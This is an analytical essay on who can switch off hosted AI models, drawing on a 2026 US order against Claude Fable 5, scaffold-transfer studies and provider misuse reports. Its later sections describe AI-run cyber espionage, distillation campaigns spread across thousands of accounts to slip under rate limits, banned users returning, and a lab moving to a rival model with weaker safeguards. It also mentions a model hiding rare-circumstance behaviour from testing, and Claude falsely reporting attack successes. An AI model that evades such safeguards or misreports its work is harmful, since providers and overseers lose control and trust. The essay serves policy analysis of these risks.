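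The Commission had already published a package on 3 June, nine days before the order, that includes a four-level sovereignty classification for cloud and AI services, according to DigiconAsia. After the order, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe proposed a law to favour European technology and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies, according to a Politico report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. European experts disagreed about what to do next, and The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* points out that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation to catch up quickly.

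The sovereignty argument is strongest on control. European customers had no say when the United States imposed or lifted the restriction, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A better contract with Anthropic would not have protected them, since the order overrode whatever Anthropic had promised. An agreement between governments might have, but the order also conflicted with Washington's own programme to sell American AI to its allies (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

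It is much less clear that the order was aimed at Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response, and that neither would make it a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The facts mostly support him, because American customers lost the models too. Still, a country that depends on a foreign model can lose access through the other government's mistakes as well as its hostility. The worry outlasted the order, and in October *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still described the brief shutdown as feeding Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

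Companies reacted more calmly than politicians. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says most European businesses still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. Analysts in the article expect more companies to mix American and European suppliers.

Nobody appears to have published figures on what the shutdown cost customers or how many switched provider. The losses were probably limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and older Claude models kept working. Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that businesses around the world had built their workflows on the model, which is hard to believe after three days. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have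 done far more damage.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. The San Jose start-up makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it calls integral to its platform. TechSpot reports that it also claimed each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Suing Anthropic would have been difficult, because Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspensions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which may have left the court little to decide.

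Spencer Fane advises customers to address the risk of government-ordered suspensions in their contracts. An 18-day suspension fell between the short outages that service credits usually cover and the long ones that justify ending an agreement. The firm suggests clauses that require notice of a threatened order, a tested substitute model and reduced fees while the model is unavailable.

### Who can switch off a model in the customer's own cloud

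Running a closed model inside one's own cloud account did not protect builders from such an order in June. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may control the account, the network and the logs, but the cloud company holds the weights and decides which models it serves. Those companies are also subject to US law.

A classified military network is a better test, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had already been arguing about one. Their contract dispute began when the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's usage policies, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.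 The Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic sued.

The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic might tamper with its tools during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, replied in a court filing on 20 March that Anthropic "does not have the access required to disable the technology" or to change the model's behaviour before or during operations, according to Wired's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic repeated the point in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, Newsday reported. It said that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no kill switch, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

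Anthropic's case depended on this claim, but the claim is plausible. A supplier cut off from a network can't send it a command or replace the model on it. The public accounts of the filings don't settle whether a supplier could hide something in a model before delivery. Pentagon testing would catch a model that performed badly, but could miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic's argument also doesn't cover later versions. A supplier that cannot disable a delivered model can still decline to provide the next one. The Pentagon could keep running the Claude it had, but its copy would fall further behind with each release.

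## How much capability a builder keeps after a cut-off

Unlike the Pentagon, a company that reaches Claude through an API has no copy of the model to keep running after a cut-off. It would still have its prompts, code, logs and test results, but it would need another model to use them with. How much of the product's capability it keeps therefore depends on how much of the same work that model can do, which varies from almost all of it to very little.

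### Four tests of ownership

A builder fully owns an asset if they can run it without anyone's permission, keep it unchanged, modify it and pass it on. The table applies these tests to what a builder might have on the day access ends.

| Asset | Run without consent | Keep unchanged | Modify | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only with a model that needs no consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's code | The code, but not its model calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
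| Logged outputs | Yes, as records | Yes | Yes | Yes, but contracts limit training on them |
| Hosted fine-tuned model | No | No | Only through the provider | No |
| Closed model in the customer's own cloud | No | Until the host withdraws it | Only if the host offers tuning | No |
| Downloaded open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Usually, within the licence |

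Logged outputs remain useful after a cut-off. Programs the model wrote still run, and saved answers that customers accepted make good test cases for a new model. The main limit is the contractual ban on using outputs to train competing models.

A hosted fine-tuned model fails nearly every test, but the builder can reuse the training examples to tune an open-weight model. A closed model in the customer's own cloud account does little better, because the cloud company holds the weights.

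Downloaded weights come closest to full ownership, but their licences differ. The research institute Epoch AI's table of models sorts open weights into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial. It lists GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, two strong Chinese models, as unrestricted, Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted, and the older Baichuan-7B as non-commercial. A licence can make a use unlawful even though the copy still runs, which is a serious limit for a company with customers and auditors.

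### Weights on rented computers

Many builders who hold weights do not own machines that can run them. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than one ordinary graphics card holds. So they rent servers from a cloud company, which can close the account either by its own choice or under a government order.

This builder can run the model on any host that consents. If one cloud closes the account, the builder can copy the weights to another and get back the same model, which the scaffold is already tuned to. The move takes days of work, and the new host may charge more. A customer of a closed model cannot do this, because no other host is allowed to serve the model once its developer refuses.

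Moving to another host works only if the builder keeps a copy of the weights outside the rented machines and the new host has enough free capacity. The new host's software must also run the model in much the same way, and hosts differ in this. An order covering every cloud company in a country, or a severe chip shortage, would prevent the move. With those exceptions, it seems right to count weights on rented computers as held capability.

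A builder who calls an open-weight model through a hosting company's API is in a weaker position than one who has downloaded the weights, because the host can change the service without notice. But the builder can still download the weights as long as the developer publishes them.

### Measuring what remains

Let *P*(*m*, *s*) be the performance of model *m* with scaffold *s* on the builder's own tasks. Let *H* be the set of models that the builder can still use after losing *m*. Then:

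remaining capability = the largest *P*(*h*, *s*) over all *h* in *H*

loss = *P*(*m*, *s*) − remaining capability

Here is an invented example with two possible substitutes.

| Model | Score alone | Score with the scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, now lost | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Substitute A | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Substitute B | 44 | 49 | 5 |

Before the cut-off, the scaffold added 20 points to the model's score. The best substitute is now A, which scores 52 with the scaffold. The builder loses 18 points at the cut-off but keeps a scaffold that still adds 12. Ten of the lost points are the difference between the two models alone (50 − 40), and the other eight arise because the scaffold helps A less than it helped the lost model (20 − 12). B scores higher than A without the scaffold, so a builder who chose a substitute from a public ranking of models would pick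 B and end up three points lower than with A.

The scaffold's part of the loss can also be negative. If the scaffold helps the substitute more than it helped the original model, it offsets some of the difference between the two models.

How much capability a builder keeps depends on what belongs in *H*. A dispute with one provider removes that provider's models, while an order like the one in June removes particular models for everybody. If *H* includes only weights the builder holds, the result is their held capability, which is what they could do without any provider's consent.

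The number of points a builder loses on a test is also a poor guide to how much value it loses. A fall from 70% to 52% would end the business if customers will pay only for a product that succeeds at least 60% of the time, but customers wouldn't notice the fall if 50% is good enough for them.

### Moving a tuned scaffold to another model

Several studies from 2026 provide real numbers for the formula by tuning a scaffold on one model, then running it unchanged on others. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an AI system rewrote a coding agent's scaffold over ten rounds while GPT-5.4 did tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands. In *MemoHarness* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues started with GPT-5.3-Codex and built a scaffold that also looks up similar past cases before each new task. They tested it on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks they had not used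 for tuning.

| Study | Model | Starting scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 (source of the tuning) | 69.7 | 77.0 | +7.3 |
| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 | +6.3 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 | +10.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 | +5.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex (source of the tuning) | 72.2 | 80.6 | +8.4 |
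| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 69.4 | +8.3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0 | 58.3 | +5.3 |
| | GLM-5 | 50.0 | 73.3 | +23.3 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 50.0 | 53.8 | +3.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4 | 52.8 | +8.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | +11.1 |

If a builder with the tuned GPT-5.4 agent lost access to OpenAI's models and could choose only from the other three in that group, the best substitute would be Qwen 3.6 Plus, at 62.5, a loss of 14.5 points. The difference between the two models under the starting scaffold accounts for 13.5 of those points. The remaining point is scaffold gain that would be lost in the switch, though most of the gain would carry over.

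Qwen 3.6 Plus is also a closed model that customers reach through an API. A builder who wanted to depend on no provider could run DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, and score 61.8, which is 0.7 points lower than with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The results from Huang and colleagues look even better for builders. With the tuned scaffold, GLM-5, whose weights are public, reaches 73.3, only 7.3 points below the lost model. With the starting scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best substitute and GLM-5 was 11 points behind it. Real scaffolds can therefore change which substitute is best, as in the invented example. But each of the 18 tasks is worth 5.6 points and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact order of the models could easily change in a rerun. Huang and colleagues give the same caution.

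In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's coding score from 58.5 to 75.8, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by only 2.6 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by 0.3. In *HarnessNet* (2026), three small models without a scaffold failed most tasks in a text game about household chores. With a single scaffold tuned on Qwen3.5-9B, all three reached similar scores, including a Gemma model from a different family. In that game, the scaffold supplied most of the ability, and nearly all of its gain carried over to the other models.

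The gains tend to be larger on models that start lower, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is an exception. *Agentic Harness Engineering* suggests that a stronger model works out for itself much of what the scaffold would otherwise provide. If so, a scaffold loses value when its builder moves to a stronger model and keeps more of its value when the builder moves to a weaker one, as a cut-off usually requires.

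These results probably overstate how well scaffolds in general carry over to another model. The comparisons begin with a working scaffold, so they mainly measure how well the last round of refinement carries over. The researchers were also presenting their own methods. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares its tuning method with two competing ones. Its scaffold, tuned with Claude Opus 4.6, raised the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6% on a test of general assistants. Scaffolds from the competing methods, also moved from Opus to Haiku, added only 1.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

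In *ExpHarness* (2026), scaffolds moved from another model still helped but generally did worse than scaffolds trained on the model using them. A builder who rebuilds after a cut-off can therefore expect to recover some of the loss.

### Which parts carry over

The studies of prompts alone are less encouraging than the studies of whole scaffolds. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts that software had optimised for one model and tested them on others. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. In one that improved, a prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

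*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested optimised prompts moved between models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and about nine answers in ten stayed the same. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as well, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* offers a reason. The paper tests each part of the finished scaffold by adding it alone to the starting version, still with GPT-5.4. The notes that the agent keeps between tasks added 5.6 points, the new tools 3.3, and the code that checks the agent's work before it finishes 2.2. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points because many of its instructions only made sense with the other parts in place.

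A tool that lists the relevant files does the same job for any model that can call it, while the effect of an instruction's wording depends on the model. GPT-4's behavior changed enough within three months in 2023 to eliminate the gain from a step-by-step prompt. It's reasonable to expect tools, notes and checks to keep more of their value after a cut-off than prompt wording does, though none of these studies moved both kinds of asset between the same models.

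### When the scaffold doesn't fit

The clearest warning comes from *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with several scaffolds on 39 tasks. In each task, an agent tries to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. CORE-Agent is a scaffold for this test, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding harness, Codex CLI is OpenAI's, and OpenCode works with models from many companies. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

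| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100 | 51.3 |
| Claude Code | 92.3 | Not tested |
| Codex CLI | Not tested | 94.9 |
| OpenCode | 82.1 | 84.6 |

If a builder using CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 lost access to Anthropic's models and moved the scaffold unchanged to GPT-5.4, their score would fall from 100% to 51.3%. Replacing the scaffold with Codex CLI as well would bring it back to 94.9%, two tasks short of a perfect score, so GPT-5.4 could do nearly all the work. Across all the models tried with CORE-Agent, the most common failure was computing the wrong quantity, which accounted for 14 of 26 failures. Of those 26, 19 came with GPT-5.4.

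The formula for remaining capability holds the scaffold fixed, so it describes the day of the cut-off. Estimating what the builder can reach a few weeks later requires taking the maximum over scaffolds as well as models. In this case the second estimate is almost 44 points higher, but to reach it the builder has to give up the scaffold, which they thought they owned.

OpenCode, a model-neutral scaffold, scores slightly higher when moved from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4. But it scores lower with each model than the best scaffold for that model, by 18 points for Opus 4.6 and about 10 for GPT-5.4 (or 13 against Codex CLI at the same high reasoning setting). A small loss after a cut-off can mean that the builder started with less capability, so a builder comparing designs should look at the remaining capability as well as the loss.

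This sort of mismatch makes public rankings a poor way to choose a substitute. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) runs many models on the same tasks, with one general scaffold and several specialised ones. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed 29,923 of its test runs, covering 54 models, to see whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 for a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 for an earlier version of the test that Nadgir and colleagues used. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

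Agreement between scaffolds was highest on the same kind of task where CORE-Agent and GPT-5.4 worked so badly together. Even when average agreement is high, a scaffold can still fail with one model, which may be the only one the builder has left. Hardy and colleagues also found that rankings of complete systems were highly reliable (0.94 to 0.99), while rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable (0.15 to 0.84). A leaderboard can therefore reliably identify a strong combination of model and scaffold without showing builders which model will work best with their own scaffold. Testing more tasks barely helps, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

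Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found the same thing in public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The best and worst entries typically differed by 15.6 points when they used the same model with different scaffolds, and by 12.0 points when they used the same scaffold with different models. Two scaffolds, Agentless and EPAM's agent, ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. The entries came from different teams at different dates, so some of the differences between scaffolds may come from differences in the teams' effort or skill.

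Training can also cause a mismatch between a model and a scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) improved a model and its scaffold together, but most of the gain disappeared when the model ran under an unfamiliar scaffold on a different set of tasks. On another coding test, one version of the model solved 35.0% of tasks under the scaffold developed alongside it and 24.7% under a simple outside scaffold. The major providers now both train models and build scaffolds, so a builder's own scaffold may start at a disadvantage.

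Developers can also train a model to depend less on a particular scaffold. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training on many kinds of tools and prompts, and reports tests of the model in several scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek concludes that the model's ability carries across them. This is the developer's own claim, but a model with this property would be a good substitute even if it were not the strongest one available.

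### The loss in months

A builder who loses every closed model at once must fall back on open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Under a generous rule, an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model's estimated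 score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025.

Losing all closed models is therefore like going back four to six months for a product that ran on the best one, but a product that ran on an older model may lose almost nothing. A closed model that was the best at its release would have an open-weight equal on this index after about six months. Recent closed models last about 13 months, so for roughly half that time a builder could replace one with open weights and keep the same average score.

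That conclusion depends heavily on the estimated lag, which Epoch AI says may be too short for two reasons. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers optimise more for public benchmarks. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch AI's figures, that would make the lag eight to 12 months, and developers would retire most closed models at about the time an equally capable open model arrived. The post also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly.

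The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal site that uses a different index, calculated in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on that index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

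All these figures compare models, and a scaffold can widen or narrow the gap. The Epoch AI estimate predates Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and several strong open-weight releases, so the lag at the end of 2026 could be shorter or longer.

### Asset or rental

One view is that scaffolds are lasting assets because models are becoming interchangeable. In the transfer studies, nearly every model tested gained from a scaffold tuned on another, which supports this view. So does the quality of recent open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If that is right, a coding product's value lies in its tools, tests and knowledge of customers' code, and its builder can buy a model elsewhere.

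The opposing view is that a builder only rents the capability, because the model supplies the ability and the scaffold directs it. The GPT-5.4 example supports this, since almost all of the 14.5-point loss came from the model. Stronger models also seem to need scaffolds less. IDC expects models and harnesses to become more tightly integrated, which lets a provider tune each to the other. A builder's own harness may then add little to the newest models, and outsiders may be unable to match the provider's combination.

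Both views overgeneralise from real cases. The scaffold in *HarnessNet* kept nearly all its value on a new model, while CORE-Agent lost about half its score with a model that was fully able to do the work. Whether a builder owns a capability depends on which models remain available, how much the scaffold helps them, and how much performance customers need.

How much capability a builder would keep after a cut-off can change without any action on their part. If a developer releases stronger open weights, builders whose scaffolds work with them would keep more. If the leading laboratories widen their lead over open models, or sell their best models only with their own harnesses, the same builders would keep less. At present, a builder of ordinary coding or office tools could probably restore most of their product's capability with some weeks of work. A builder whose product works only with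 the newest frontier model would lose that capability when access ends.

### Spare suppliers and spare weights

The cheapest precaution is to use more than one supplier. Two accounts for the same model count as one supplier. Models from different developers give better protection, and models from different countries also protect against some government orders.

A second supplier reduces the loss only if the builder has tested the scaffold with that supplier's model. When a model fails a builder's tests, Chishti and colleagues recommend adapting the prompts, then revising the workflow, then activating a fallback and running the tests again. A builder can take the same steps with a substitute model before needing it. Since scaffolds tuned for a particular model do better than transferred ones, the best protection is a separately tuned version for each supplier, though each version needs its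 own testing. Many small companies will reasonably settle for one tuned version and a second that works but isn't tuned.

Open weights can act as a reserve. The builder downloads a model, confirms that the scaffold runs with it, and rents machines only when a cut-off comes. A stored model falls behind quickly, however. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025 and its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. A builder who had kept only the older model would have widened an average gap of eight points by six.

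### Cursor's own models

The third precaution is to train a model, and Cursor went furthest with this among well-known builders. It released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025, while still selling access to Claude and OpenAI's models. It built a later version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. By starting from public weights, Cursor avoided the most expensive stage of training and got a model that no American lab could withdraw.

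Cursor then looked for help with a stronger model. When SpaceX confirmed in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor, it said its AI unit had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). By September, according to IDC, SpaceX's Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful adoption among Cursor's users.

When OpenAI announced its withdrawal in August, Cursor could still offer Claude, Grok and several open-weight models in the same editor. IDC thought this range gave developers flexibility but exposed Cursor to every supplier's changes in price, access and allegiance. It expected Cursor to depend more on Anthropic if OpenAI left. OpenAI stayed, so nobody found out how well the other models would have replaced OpenAI's.

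Cursor could fall back on its own model, Composer, and its sale to SpaceX gave it the computing power and research staff to train a better one. But OpenAI withdrew because of the sale. The strongest model Cursor could count on belonged to its new owner, which could decide who used it.

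## What revocability does to limit the spread of capability

A provider's power to withdraw a model is a risk for builders, but it also gives people who worry about dangerous uses of AI a reason to keep strong models behind an API. The provider can stop serving a customer who turns out to be a criminal or a spy. In both cases, the effect of a cut-off depends on how much the customer can still do afterwards.

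### The argument for structured access

Researchers used to argue mainly about what to publish. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of its GPT-2 model first, believing that they would write less convincing fake news than the largest one. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but left out the code that turned its output into text.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) finds that releasing smaller models and withholding code are both too crude. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. DialoGPT was released without some of its code, so users either got no text from it or found replacement code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that sharing files and instructions gives people either too little to use a technology or enough to use it for anything. The developer also can't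 take the files back or stop recipients from passing them on.

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that its developer controls. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and keeps users from altering it or rebuilding it without the restrictions. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His main example was GPT-3. OpenAI sorted its possible uses into generally safe, forbidden, and judged case by case, and could block customers who broke the rules.

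Later debate about open release has often turned on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The same test applies to a cut-off, which prevents only the harm that the customer could not do without the model. For a cut-off to take a dangerous capability away from someone, five things have to be true:

1. The harmful task needs the hosted model.
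2. The provider can recognise the harmful user.
3. The provider acts before the harm is done.
4. The user cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.
5. The user has not already taken something that lets them carry on.

If any of these is false, the cut-off may still cost the user time or money, but the capability remains within reach.

### How much attackers need the model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

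The group relied mostly on common open-source security testing tools. Claude ran them faster than people could, but it sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results. Without Claude, the group would still have had its tools and staff and could presumably have continued more slowly. A month before that report, OpenAI (2025) had described a similar pattern among the more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024, with attackers using AI to speed up old methods but not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

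By September 2026 this had changed, at least for less skilled attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who attacked many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled operators. The model supplies most of these attackers' capability, so losing access should hurt them much more than it would hurt a state agency. But they can download free software that automates the stages of an attack. An attacker who loses access to Claude keeps that software, much as a legitimate builder keeps theirs, and needs only another model strong enough to run it.

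### Telling attackers from customers

The operators in the espionage case claimed to work for security firms, and each task they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Providers have few simpler signs of misuse to rely on. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and they question the common assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are.

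Laboratories that collect Claude's answers to train their own models are even harder to recognise, because their requests can be ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless on its own but looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

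Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each customer can make. Anthropic's figures show that this would catch only the least careful campaigns, because requests can be spread across thousands of accounts. At its peak, a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Another, which it attributes to Xiaomi, averaged about 13 a day per account. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six a day each. A programmer using a coding agent can send more than that in a few minutes. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, and Anthropic says it now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

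Resold and stolen access make it harder to identify whose access to revoke. A reseller can mix a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers, and a thief using a stolen key looks like the company that owns it. In one case, criminals used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have helped, since the owner was a genuine customer.

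### Whether the ban comes in time

After detecting the espionage operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its full extent and banned accounts as it found them. It did not say when the operation had begun, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had been using Claude. A ban ends the use of Claude but doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its continuing access to victims' networks to other teams.

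Hosting the model let Anthropic identify and warn the affected organisations, because the group was sending its work through Anthropic's servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have seen the attack. This advantage of hosting doesn't depend on an early ban.

Ten days is longer than some recent intrusions took. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one in which criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. When attacks move this fast, account bans mostly prevent later attacks, and the classifiers that block individual requests have a better chance of stopping one in progress.

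Influence operations usually move more slowly, so the provider has more time to revoke access. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned the accounts before they did any visible harm, but the bans may not have prevented any, because most of the posts were already drawing little or no response.

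Banned users often return. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new accounts replaced banned ones in the networks that resell Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. The February 2026 edition adds that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

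Neither company appears to have published how many banned groups return, or how long they take to do so. The companies also choose which cases to describe, and Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical. Attackers whom nobody detected do not appear in the reports. The reports are good evidence that providers can interrupt an operation and make it harder to run, but they can't show how often bans stop one for good.

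The clearest sign of lasting pressure comes from a safeguard. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve the cyber skills of its GLM models but gave up because Fable's cyber filter spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Strict safeguards at one provider can therefore lead an attacker to switch to a competitor, and they limit the capability only if the competitor's model is weaker or equally well protected.

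### How soon a substitute appears

In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched Fable 5 on some of the abilities that led to the June order against it. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, has public weights. If the tests are right, switching off Fable could not keep these abilities from anyone with a copy of Kimi and the hardware to run it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks more generally in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and also ran them through simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first access to full compromise and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

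| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The newer range of four to seven months is close to Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, but it mainly describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek's model did worse in the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model even at release.

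AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to get the most out of them. But the simulated networks have no defenders, and AISI relies less on them than on the short tasks. It warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched those two between August and November.

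A test later in July showed how large the remaining gap was. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures how far models can get towards a working exploit, using 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The highest level is running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

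| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

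Officials feared that attackers could reach the abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable, and no open-weight model seems to have offered a substitute for those abilities in July. If Fable's guardrails were as weak as officials believed, restricting access could have limited the spread of those abilities.

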